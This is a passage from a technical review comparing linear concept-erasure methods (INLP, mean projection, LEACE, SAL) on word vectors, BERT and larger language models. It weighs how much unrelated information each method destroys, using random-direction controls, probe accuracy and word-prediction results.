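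In some experiments, INLP probably stopped because it reached a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe 20 rounds as the setting in the original study, and three of their six INLP edits took exactly 20. After one of these, on unmasked c-pos, a probe still scored 33.91%, about two points above the majority baseline, so INLP might have deleted even more without a limit. Elazar and colleagues also fixed the number of rounds in advance when they erased one tag at a time, such as the distinction between nouns and all other words. They ran 60 rounds per tag, although erasing such a distinction requires deleting only one direction.

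### Nominal counts and measured rank

In the reproduction, masked f-pos has a nominal count of 900 weight vectors in a 768-dimensional space, so at least 132 of them added no new direction.

Most of this dependence probably arises within rounds, not between them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, at least for two classes, each round's weights are at right angles to all earlier ones. Training starts from zero weights, and each step adds a multiple of a data vector. Earlier rounds have already removed their directions from the data, so the new weights can't contain them. With more than two classes, the weight vectors within one round can overlap. For least squares, the K weight vectors, one per class, add up to zero because every word belongs to one class and its labels always add up to one. At most K − 1 of the vectors are therefore independent.

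SVM weights need not add up to zero, so this is only a rough guide to the BERT experiments. For unmasked c-pos, the nominal count exceeds the measured drop by 42 directions, and one redundant vector per round would account for 20 of them. Neither study reports how many weight vectors were independent.

Rank measurements are uncertain. Before any edit, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured a rank of 739 for the unmasked vectors and 760 for the masked ones. After MP erased c-pos, the rank of the unmasked vectors appeared to rise by 17, which is impossible for a projection in exact arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the projection may have removed noise.

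The way software computes rank offers a more specific explanation. The ranks were computed with the numerical library NumPy, which measures how large the data are along each independent direction and, by default, ignores directions below a threshold proportional to the largest. If an edit shrinks the largest direction, the threshold falls, and existing small directions begin to count toward the rank.

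The published figures fit this explanation closely. After MP, the measured rank was 727 for dep, 723 for f-pos and 756 for c-pos, in both the masked and the unmasked condition. Each figure is exactly 768 minus the number of classes. This suggests that the unedited vectors really had a rank of about 768, and that the starting figures of 739 and 760 were too low. (The 12 mean differences for c-pos span only 11 directions, so one lost direction remains unexplained. Rounding error in the projection could account for it.)

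If the true starting rank was 768, the unmasked drops under INLP were about 658 for dep, 646 for f-pos and 227 for c-pos, instead of 629, 617 and 198. This correction of 29 makes little difference to the INLP results, but it is larger than MP's entire edit for c-pos.

Similar nominal counts can also correspond to very different losses. In Elazar and colleagues' masked experiment on dep, the count was 820 and word accuracy fell to 4.67%. Deleting 820 random directions, which leaves nothing of a 768-dimensional vector, gave the same accuracy, and they conclude that INLP had removed all the information. In the reproduction, masked f-pos had a higher count, 900, but the edited vectors kept a rank of about 320. Both teams still used the nominal count to decide how many random directions to delete for comparison.

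## What unrelated information is lost?

The number of directions INLP deletes does not measure how much useful information the vectors lose, because some directions may carry little that later computations use. Researchers have therefore checked what else changes after the edit, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, 300 rounds on BERT's vectors lowered a retrained classifier's accuracy by less than six points. In another, 20 rounds reduced a classifier's accuracy to chance.

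### Nearest neighbours

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the original INLP experiments on gender in GloVe vectors, which are static word vectors with 300 numbers each. INLP needed 12 to 14 rounds to bring a linear classifier as close to chance as MP did in one step.

They then looked at the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 randomly chosen words. Removing gender should hardly affect the neighbours of words such as "measure" or "crack". MP replaced 8 of the 120 neighbours, and 35 rounds of INLP replaced 43. For 22 given names, whose neighbours should change, MP replaced 24 of 66 and INLP replaced 56.

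The two methods also differ in the kind of neighbours they introduce. Of MP's 24 new neighbours for given names, 14 were other given names, including five of the opposite gender, which is what removing gender should produce. Of INLP's new neighbours, 46 were not regularly spelled names. INLP changed the neighbours of "Robert" from Richard, William and James to "pattinson", "mccammon" and "blacksportsonline", and those of "Sophia" from Anna, Lydia and Julia to "hagia", "antipolis" and "topkapi". It seems to have removed some information other than gender that marks these words as given names.

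Ravfogel and colleagues published the INLP neighbour lists in 2020 and saw no significant damage in them. They pointed out that many of the new neighbours of given names are surnames, which are gender-neutral. Some of the changes to random words are also harmless. For example, "finals" lost "playoffs" and "championship" but gained "semifinal" and "quarterfinals". Others are harder to defend. For "initial", two misspellings of the word replaced "prior" and "following". Because some replacements are harmless, the count of 43 overstates the loss of meaning. Still, few of the 43 have any obvious connection to gender.

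### Rounds after the concept is gone

INLP also improved the GloVe vectors on SimLex-999, a standard test made of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. A set of vectors scores well if its similarities correlate with those ratings, and the GloVe score rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising, since a projection can only remove information. They suggested that many words have a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, so removing it brings the vectors closer to human judgement.

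If so, MP should produce a similar gain, but it raised the score only to 0.385. Either INLP's later rounds removed subtler traces of gender that MP had missed, or the gain had little to do with gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the increase came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when the gender classifier's accuracy was already near chance. They then replaced the directions removed in the later rounds with random ones and ran each version 500 times.

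| Edit | SimLex-999 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| MP | 0.385 |
| 35 random directions | 0.447 (mean) |
| MP, then 34 random directions | 0.478 (mean) |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random directions | 0.486 (mean) |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

INLP's score lies within the 95% interval for both mixed versions, so on this test rounds 9 to 35 did no more than random directions would have. Removing only random directions, with no attempt to find gender, produces almost two-thirds of the gain. Haghighatkhah and colleagues conclude that the improvement is a side effect of reducing the number of dimensions. A better score after INLP is therefore no evidence that the deleted information was about gender, or that the vectors lost nothing of value.

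The researchers drew these random directions from the span of the data and weighted them by variance, so directions along which words differ a lot were more likely to be chosen. Deleting such a direction changes the vectors more than deleting a uniformly random one would, so a uniform control might have produced a smaller gain.

They ran the same check on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether male names are closer to stereotypically male words than female names are. A score of zero means no association.

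| Word groups | 1 round of INLP | MP | 35 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics and art | 0.347 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| Science and art | 0.203 | 0.110 | −0.310 |

INLP's scores ended closer to zero than MP's in the first two tests, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its extra rounds removed more bias. The scores reached MP's level within two to four rounds, rose again, and dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25, long after linear guarding was achieved. In the third test, they passed zero, leaving an association in the opposite direction. MP followed by the removal of 34 random directions matched INLP on average in the first test, did slightly worse in the second, and ended near zero in the third.

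Removing only random directions made most WEAT scores slightly worse, so reducing the bias requires removing gender first. After that, there is no sign that further INLP rounds remove gender any better than removing random directions does. The test uses only about eight words per group, so some of the changes in score may reflect the choice of words.

In newer models, too, removing extra directions can bring no extra protection. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, erased seven traits, such as sycophancy, from the vectors of three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on each class, for which chance is 0.5. Removing one LEACE direction lowered it from 0.893 to 0.663, and removing 20 INLP directions lowered it to 0.669. Accuracy may have stayed above chance after both edits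 because the researchers fitted them on only 120 examples. They did not generate text from the edited vectors, so it is unknown how much removing the other 19 directions harms the models' output.

### Damage in the first round

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that the first INLP projection can do damage that later ones cannot repair, so stopping earlier would not always prevent the loss of other information. According to Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, researchers see the large number of projections as the main reason for this loss.

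Their theorem covers fixed vectors and two-valued labels. It builds on their result that a maximum-margin probe can give weight to features other than the concept, even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. For example, if the concept is gender and the same vectors are used for a main task such as predicting profession, the gender probe may rely partly on profession features. Projecting out the probe's weights then mixes the two kinds of feature.

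Suppose the first number in each vector encodes profession, with positive values for professors, and the second encodes gender. The gender probe has learned the weights (0.6, 0.8), so it relies partly on profession. The table shows what happens to two professors of different genders.

| | Original vector | After deleting (0.6, 0.8) | After deleting (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First professor | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | (1, 0) |
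| Second professor | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | (1, 0) |

Before the INLP step, a profession classifier that used only the first number classified both professors correctly, regardless of gender. After the step, it misclassifies the first professor but not the second, so its answer now depends on gender. Deleting the gender coordinate instead would have avoided this.

A second round can't undo the mixing. If p and g are the original profession and gender values, the first number is now 0.64p − 0.48g and the second is a fixed multiple of it, so removing the remaining gender information also removes the remaining profession information.

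The theorem includes a more extreme case in which the probe uses only main-task features, so the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept intact.

### Clean classifiers and correlated labels

To test this on real data, Kumar and colleagues built "clean" classifiers, which could not have learned to use the concept. For example, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences using only examples with the same value for negation. They then froze the classifier, ran 20 rounds of INLP on its input vectors to remove the concept, and measured its accuracy. In their view, a precise edit should leave a clean classifier unchanged.

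One experiment varied how often the main-task label and the concept label agreed in the data given to INLP, from 50% of examples (no correlation) upwards.

| Dataset | Main task | Erased concept | Main-task accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Chance, if the labels were correlated |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, if the labels were correlated |
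| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60%, if the labels were correlated |
| Synthetic text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Chance, at every correlation tested |

These results help separate the two causes of damage, the number of rounds and the correlation between labels. On MultiNLI, the classifier still did better than guessing after 20 rounds when the labels were uncorrelated, so the number of rounds alone cannot explain the collapse. On the synthetic text, a stronger correlation made the classifier fail sooner, but the failure still took repeated rounds to develop.

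Stopping early did not help on the synthetic text. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested choosing the number of rounds by how much main-task performance one is willing to give up. With labels that agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round. By then, changing only a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%. INLP was supposed to remove length, but it had made the classifier depend on length when it had not done so before.

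However, part of this damage comes from the goal of linear guarding rather than from INLP. Suppose that 80% of the men in a dataset and 20% of the women are professors, and a classifier gives professors a score of 1 and everyone else −1. Its average score is 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women. Linear guarding requires every linear score to have the same average for both groups, so any edit that achieves it must change this classifier's output, even though the classifier never used gender. If Kumar and colleagues' test requires no change at all, MP and LEACE therefore also fail it when the concept and the task are correlated in the data used to fit the edit.

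Other projection methods need not fail as badly. If the vectors consist only of profession and gender, each coded as 1 or −1, and the groups are equally large, mean projection (MP) lowers the profession score of male professors to about 0.29 and raises that of female professors to about 1.18. The average scores of men and women become equal, and every profession prediction is still correct. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proposes a projection designed to protect the task further by keeping the covariance with the task labels.

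The original INLP paper contains similar evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, then removed information about whether each tweet was in African American or Standard American English, which they used as a proxy for the author's race. They varied the share of positive tweets written in African American English and retrained the network's last layer after this removal.

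| Share of positive tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

The accuracy loss grows from one point to 17, but not all of it is collateral damage. When race and sentiment are correlated, race helps to predict sentiment, which is probably why the starting accuracy rises from 76% to 84%. Perfectly removing race would also remove that advantage, so only the further fall from 76% to 67%, about half of the total, suggests a loss of other information.

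Sentiment accuracy also depended on the number of rounds. In the 80% condition, it fell only slightly over the first 180 rounds and more steeply afterwards.

### Predicting professions from biographies

In other experiments, INLP left the main task nearly intact. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to sort 393,423 online biographies, from a dataset De-Arteaga and colleagues collected in 2019, into 28 professions. They erased gender with 100 rounds of INLP for word counts, 150 for FastText word vectors, and 300 for BERT vectors, then retrained the classifier on the edited input. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment and added MP.

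| Input | Accuracy before any edit | INLP, 2020 | INLP, 2022 | MP, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| FastText vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| BERT vectors | 80.9% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 75.2% |

For this experiment, MP deleted one direction per profession, so at most 28 in total. On BERT's vectors, INLP's 300 rounds lowered profession accuracy by only half a point more than MP did. Most of the loss of five or six points therefore seems to come from the strict goal both methods shared, equalising men and women within every profession. The *LEACE* paper supports this. LEACE equalised the genders only across the whole dataset, and profession accuracy fell by two points, from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier raised it to 78.1%.

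Two differences may explain why 300 rounds did so little harm here when 20 rounds ruined Kumar and colleagues' classifiers. First, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the profession classifier, so it could use whatever traces of profession remained in the other 468 or so dimensions, while Kumar and colleagues kept theirs frozen in the main experiments. Second, Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned the underlying language model, RoBERTa, on each real dataset's main task, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few directions. BERT had not been fine-tuned to predict professions, so the information was probably more spread out.

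A retrained classifier shows what information survives in some usable form, but amnesic probing depends on whether the model's existing output layer can still use the edited vectors. The results on the biographies are therefore weak evidence that INLP is safe for amnesic probing.

### Distance from the original vectors

The distance an edit moves the vectors is an indirect measure of damage. The *LEACE* paper plots gender accuracy against the mean squared distance from BERT's original vectors for INLP, LEACE and RLACE, which searches for a projection by training it against a classifier. Only LEACE brought accuracy down to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not, and it had to delete several dozen dimensions to achieve linear guarding.

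LEACE and an orthogonal projection can move the vectors by different distances and keep the same information, so distance does not measure how much information is lost. A large distance mainly suggests that layers trained on the original vectors may no longer work properly.

### General language abilities

Few studies test INLP on abilities unrelated to the erased concept. The broadest comparison, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021), used INLP to remove gender information from several language models. It trained 80 successive classifiers for BERT but only 10 for GPT-2, an early text generator, because GPT-2 became unstable with more.

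| Measure | BERT | BERT after INLP | GPT-2 | GPT-2 after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 4.47 | 6.15 | 30.16 | 42.53 |
| Preference for meaningful over unrelated words | 84.2% | 80.6% | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Average on GLUE language tasks | 77.7 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 73.1 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It rose by 38% for BERT (using a version of the measure adapted to masked models) and 41% for GPT-2, while GLUE scores barely changed. The models were trained further on each GLUE task before they were tested, and Meade and colleagues suggest that this training let the models relearn what they needed. GLUE scores are therefore weak evidence of what an edit removes from a model that receives no further training.

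The survey also shows that the choice of direction can matter more than the number of rounds. SentenceDebias uses a single projection to remove the main directions along which sentences differ when their gendered words are swapped. It left BERT's perplexity almost unchanged, at 4.48, but raised GPT-2's to 65.49, much higher than INLP did.

Meade and colleagues did not compare INLP with random directions, so their results can't separate the effect of losing gender information from the effect of losing other information. They do warn that debiasing scores can improve for the wrong reason. On StereoSet, one of their tests, an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time, but so would one that chose at random. Removing gender with INLP moved BERT from 60.3% to 57.3% but made it worse at preferring meaningful words. When they tried to remove race, BERT's stereotype score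 did not improve (57.0% before, 57.3% after), and its preference for meaningful words still fell by a point.

A sharper test would check many abilities separately and compare those that should suffer with those that should not. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a test for LEACE. The experiment erased negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT-base and used five tasks to check whether the effects were specific to the erased concept. The edits passed 8 of 11 checks. One failure was on a task that required filling in "not" or "never" in template sentences. The task was probably too easy to reveal a loss, since BERT was correct 96.3% of the time before the edit.

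## Does overremoval inflate the measured damage to language modelling?

Overremoval probably inflates the measured damage by a large factor. In a 2025 experiment on BERT, erasing coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 21 percentage points with INLP, but by only 7 with Mean Projection and 4 with LEACE. The other two methods may leave behind part-of-speech information that BERT can still use, which would explain part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

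### The original results

The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in Elazar and colleagues' experiments, as published in final form in 2021. The last column is the random-direction control.

| Condition | Labels | Before the edit | After INLP | After random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | c-pos | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| | f-pos | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| | dep | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
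| Masked | c-pos | 56.98% | 33.28% | 54.55% |
| | f-pos | 56.98% | 6.01% | 24.69% |
| | dep | 56.98% | 4.67% | 4.67% |

INLP did more damage than the control in five of the six cases and tied with it in the sixth, masked dep. Both scored 4.67% there, which is BERT's score when an edit removes everything from its vectors.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech, dependency and named-entity labels are important for word prediction. Removing named-entity labels lowered accuracy from 94.00% to 83.14%, compared with 92.56% for the control. They attributed most of the damage to the loss of this specific information, not to the loss of rank alone. In the masked condition, they measured accuracy after every round and found that it fell more steeply under INLP than under the control.

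*Amnesic Probing* found that erasing dependency labels (dep) did more damage than erasing coarse part-of-speech tags (c-pos). It did not conclude that BERT relies more on dep, because the two edits removed very different shares of the space. It also suggests that INLP may have removed unrelated features along with dep, partly because it deleted so many directions.

### Three methods compared

In their 2025 reproduction, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the same tests on MP and LEACE as on INLP. They could not include the named-entity and phrase-boundary labels because the original data were unavailable.

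| Condition | Labels | INLP | Random control for INLP | MP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked (94.12% before) | c-pos | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 90.18% |
| | f-pos | 14.60% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 70.96% |
| | dep | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 86.82% |
| Masked (56.98% before) | c-pos | 33.29% | 54.29% | 48.56% | 50.44% |
| | f-pos | 13.94% | 4.67% | 34.20% | 37.60% |
| | dep | 16.96% | 9.24% | 44.61% | 48.20% |

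In the unmasked condition, INLP, MP and LEACE lower accuracy by about 21, 7 and 4 points on c-pos, 80, 29 and 23 on f-pos, and 85, 15 and 7 on dep. In the masked condition, the drops are 24, 8 and 7 points on c-pos, 43, 23 and 19 on f-pos, and 40, 12 and 9 on dep. INLP's drop is two to six times as large as MP's and two to twelve times as large as LEACE's. MP and LEACE have their own random controls, which remove 12, 45 or 41 directions, and none of these lowered accuracy by more than half a point.

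The choice of method also affects which labels seem to matter. Erasing either f-pos or dep with INLP brings accuracy close to the 4.67% floor, so the INLP results can't show which of the two BERT relies on more. With MP and LEACE, erasing f-pos reduces accuracy about two to three times as much as erasing dep.

For c-pos, the loss of rank alone explains little of the gap between the methods. Removing 240 random directions from the unmasked vectors causes a drop of 3.9 points, about as much as LEACE's edit. Subtracting each method's control from its drop still leaves 17 points for INLP, 7 for MP and 4 for LEACE. Removing INLP's directions must therefore do far more harm than removing random ones, whether they encode part of speech or something else that the output layer uses.

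The reproduction did not confirm the original INLP finding on f-pos. In the original study, unmasked accuracy was 12.31% after INLP and 56.47% after removing random directions. In the reproduction, it was 14.60% after INLP and only 4.86% after removing random directions, so by the protocol's rule there is no evidence that BERT uses f-pos. However, this control removed 765 of 768 directions, so hardly any information could remain. MP and LEACE support the original conclusion, because they reduced accuracy by 29 and 23 points, far more than their controls did.

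The result for dep reversed in the same way, and removing random directions now did more damage than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still count dep as reproduced because every version of the edit leaves BERT performing very poorly.

The c-pos results agree more closely. In the masked condition, the two teams' final accuracies were within 0.01 points of each other. In the unmasked condition, final accuracy was 11 points lower in the original study, possibly in part because it ran two extra rounds.

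Each experiment has only one reported run, so the three-point difference between MP and LEACE on unmasked c-pos would be weak evidence by itself, but LEACE did less damage than MP in all six comparisons.

### Changes too large for a missing label

The KL divergence between BERT's predictions before and after the edit offers a rough test of whether the missing label can explain the damage.

Suppose an edit removed only the label, which has K possible values. A model could then average the predictions it would make under each value, giving each a weight of 1/K. One of these is its original prediction, so the average gives every word at least 1/K of its original probability. The ratio p(v)/q(v) in the divergence formula is therefore at most K, so the divergence is at most log K.

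| Labels | Limit (ln K) | INLP, unmasked / masked | MP, unmasked / masked | LEACE, unmasked / masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-pos | 2.48 | 1.99 / 3.10 | 0.49 / 0.86 | 0.19 / 0.50 |
| f-pos | 3.81 | 6.08 / 6.08 | 1.63 / 2.09 | 1.06 / 1.37 |
| dep | 3.71 | 7.97 / 5.75 | 0.89 / 1.45 | 0.34 / 0.74 |

In these 2025 results, INLP exceeds the limit in five of six cases, while MP and LEACE always stay well below it. INLP exceeded it in all six of the original experiments, with divergences between 3.21 and 8.53. (This assumes that both teams used natural logarithms. With base 2, INLP would still exceed the limit on f-pos and dep, but not on c-pos.)

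The excess shows that INLP did more than remove the label. It may have destroyed other information or produced vectors that the output layer can't decode. This test can't distinguish the two, because BERT's output layer is fixed and can't switch to averaging over labels when the label is removed. Even an edit that removed no other information could therefore, in principle, exceed the limit.

### Which words suffer

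Both teams also reported the damage from erasing c-pos separately for each class of word that BERT had to predict. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means an improvement.

| Word class | INLP, original | Random, original | INLP, 2025 | MP, 2025 | LEACE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners | 66 | −1 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| Conjunctions | 74 | 5 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
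| Pronouns | 37 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Particles | 78 | 1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Adpositions | 36 | 2 | 22 | 0 | −9 |
| Punctuation | 34 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| Verbs | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nouns | 9 | 4 | 16 | 5 | −1 |

BERT becomes much worse at predicting determiners and conjunctions under every method, as expected if it uses part of speech. English has few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. After INLP, BERT often replaced such words with words of another class. Elazar and colleagues saw "and" become "rotate" and "of" become "say". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before INLP and for 3,982 after it.

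BERT gets worse at predicting verbs, adpositions (such as "in" and "of") and particles (such as the "to" in "to go") after INLP, but not after MP or LEACE. For verbs, this fits the idea that INLP removes unrelated information, since knowing that a word is a verb barely helps identify it. Particles are harder to explain, because they form a small class like determiners, so losing part-of-speech information should make them harder to predict too. Either INLP damages something else that BERT needs to predict them, or MP and LEACE leave enough information for BERT to recognise them.

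The 2025 breakdown seems to cover only a few hundred words, which is too few to settle whether overremoval inflates the measured damage. The published percentages are all simple fractions, in multiples of 1/34 for determiners and 1/9 for particles, so INLP's 44-point drop on particles is probably four words out of nine. The starting accuracies, such as 54% for nouns, also suggest that these are masked results, although they appear alongside the unmasked ones.

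When Elazar and colleagues erased one tag at a time from masked words, accuracy fell by 5.9 points for determiners, 3.9 for punctuation and 3.6 for adpositions, but by only 1.4 for verbs and 1.2 for nouns. The random controls lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so very little of the damage for nouns and verbs is specific to the erased tag.

### Which layer matters most

The experiments so far edit only BERT's final layer. Researchers test where part of speech matters most in the network by erasing it from one of the 12 layers, running the remaining layers and measuring word prediction at the end. Overremoval may change where part of speech appears to matter most.

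Belrose and colleagues compared the effects of LEACE and INLP on language modelling in 2023, using unmasked words and 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP's effect was largest at layer 6. They argue that INLP's result is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions.

However, Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect of unmasked c-pos at layer 11, where it reached 41 points, using INLP. The two INLP results probably differ because of the control. Elazar and colleagues subtracted the damage from removing an equal number of random directions. Belrose and colleagues plotted INLP's raw damage, and their random baseline removed only 18 directions, which matches LEACE but not INLP. If BERT's middle layers are especially sensitive to losing hundreds of directions of any kind,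 the raw damage would peak there, and subtracting the damage from random directions would remove that peak. The tag sets and the number of rounds may also have contributed.

The agreement on layer 11 contradicts an earlier view, based on probing, that BERT handles part of speech mainly in its early layers. A probe can predict part of speech from every layer, but erasing that information hurts unmasked word prediction most near the final layer.

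For masked words, Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12. Belrose and colleagues did not test masked words, so it is unclear whether LEACE would produce the same result. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between the two conditions because the edits removed different numbers of dimensions.

### Equal rank, unequal damage

An edit can do a lot of unnecessary damage even if it removes few directions. Belrose and colleagues showed this by comparing LEACE with Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) in the LLaMA and Pythia families of language models. They erased part of speech from the input to every layer and measured the result in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of text. Lower values are better.

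| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

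The random edit, which removes just as few directions at every layer, has almost no effect. LEACE and SAL both do severe damage, but SAL does more in every model. In LLaMA 7B, SAL raises the score by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL damages other useful features, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

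A difference in rank can't explain this, because both methods delete the same directions when applied to the same vectors. But the resulting vectors differ. LEACE keeps the average vector unchanged and uses correlations between features to restore what it can. SAL does neither, so the next layer receives vectors less like those it was trained on. This mismatch can then grow from layer to layer.

LEACE probably causes some damage of this kind too. The last column of the table gives the score of a baseline that uses only the frequency of each word or word piece. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should beat this baseline easily, since it could still use the rest of the context. SAL leaves all seven models below the baseline, and LEACE leaves three of the four Pythia models below it.

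The same effect appears in BERT. In theory, MP deletes the same directions as LEACE, yet in the unmasked condition its drop was almost twice LEACE's on c-pos (7.3 points against 3.9) and twice on dep (14.6 against 7.3). About half of MP's damage on these labels therefore seems to come from moving the vectors farther than necessary.

INLP moves the vectors much farther than MP or LEACE does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For masked dep, it was 0.50 after INLP, 0.81 after MP and 0.89 after LEACE. Distance doesn't explain all of the damage, because the directions that separate the word classes evidently matter more to the output layer than most others do. Removing 240 random directions from the masked vectors moved them farther than MP did on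 c-pos (a similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.88), but reduced accuracy by only 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for MP.

### Did the one-step methods remove too little?

The smaller drops under MP and LEACE could mean that INLP removes too much, or that MP and LEACE leave behind part-of-speech information that BERT can still use. In the second case, their results underestimate how much BERT relies on part of speech, and some of INLP's extra damage reflects that reliance.

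This is possible even though the output layer is linear. BERT chooses the highest of about 30,000 word scores, and such a choice can depend on more than the class means. In the earlier example of equal class means, nouns lie at −1 and 1 and verbs at 0. Now let the vocabulary have three words, each scored from that one number x:

| Word | Score | At −1 (noun) | At 0 (verb) | At 1 (noun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
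| "dog" | x | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "cat" | −x | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "run" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model scores "cat" highest at −1, "run" highest at 0 and "dog" highest at 1, so it always picks a word of the right class. Belrose and colleagues mention a related leak, in which a second classifier recovers the erased concept from the first classifier's output probabilities.

Linear traces are less likely to explain the gap, at least for c-pos. A new linear probe identified unmasked c-pos tags with 24.06% accuracy after MP and 25.87% after LEACE, both below the majority baseline. After INLP, the probe's accuracy was slightly above that baseline, yet INLP did three to five times as much damage to word prediction.

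For f-pos and dep, the one-step methods left probe accuracy about three points above the baseline in the unmasked condition, while INLP lowered it below the baseline. The masked results look similar, with one apparent exception. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues list LEACE's probe accuracy as 25.69% on dep, 14 points above the baseline, and 16.14% on c-pos. Their pre-edit accuracies for the same probes also look reversed (83.88% for dep and 72.39% for c-pos), so they probably swapped the dep and c-pos columns. If so, LEACE's results are within a point of MP's on both.

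The best evidence on nonlinear traces comes from Avitan and colleagues, who tested 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. A small neural network recovered only a few points more of the concept after LEACE than after INLP. If the same holds for part of speech in BERT, this difference can hardly account for a drop in word accuracy several times as large.

Their results also suggest that INLP can be fairly precise when it removes few directions. For each concept they erased, they chose another to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. INLP lowered accuracy on the preserved concept by no more than one point in at least 36 of 39 cases. However, they picked the round with the best erasure within this limit, so they could stop INLP before it did more harm. The concepts also had only two classes, so each round removed a single direction.

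Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested whether a classifier trained on the original vectors can still detect a concept after the edit. Such a classifier resembles BERT's output layer, which was also not trained on edited vectors. They edited vectors from BERT's final layer to erase whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and scored each method from 0 to 1 on completeness and selectivity. Completeness is 1 if the classifier gives singular and plural equal probability for the subject. Selectivity is 1 if the edit does not change a second classifier's predictions about another noun in the sentence.

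Canby and colleagues compared INLP with RLACE, another projection method. At its best setting, INLP removed 8 directions and scored 0.33 for completeness. RLACE removed 33 directions and scored 0.30. Both scored 0.78 for selectivity. Both methods left the classifier fairly confident, which supports the idea that erasure can be incomplete. But erasure was about equally incomplete for both, so this result gives no reason to think that INLP's larger effect on word prediction comes from more thorough erasure. Canby and colleagues also warn that the low completeness scores may partly reflect how classifiers behave on unfamiliar vectors.

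The same study shows that deleting a concept can understate how much BERT uses it. The AlterRep method uses INLP's classifiers but moves each vector to the opposite side of their boundaries, so that a singular subject looks plural. In most settings, this reduced how often BERT preferred the correct verb form from 98.62% to almost zero. INLP's classifiers had therefore found directions that BERT uses, but deleting them did much less damage than reversing them.

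On the other hand, LEACE can reveal a model's strong reliance on a concept without destroying much else. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small model from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. They looked for a part of the model that handled unfamiliar sentence structures well. When they used LEACE to erase phrase boundaries from every layer, this part's accuracy on such sentences fell almost to zero. Erasing dependency labels also reduced accuracy almost to zero for logical formulas, but had a smaller effect on translation into Japanese.

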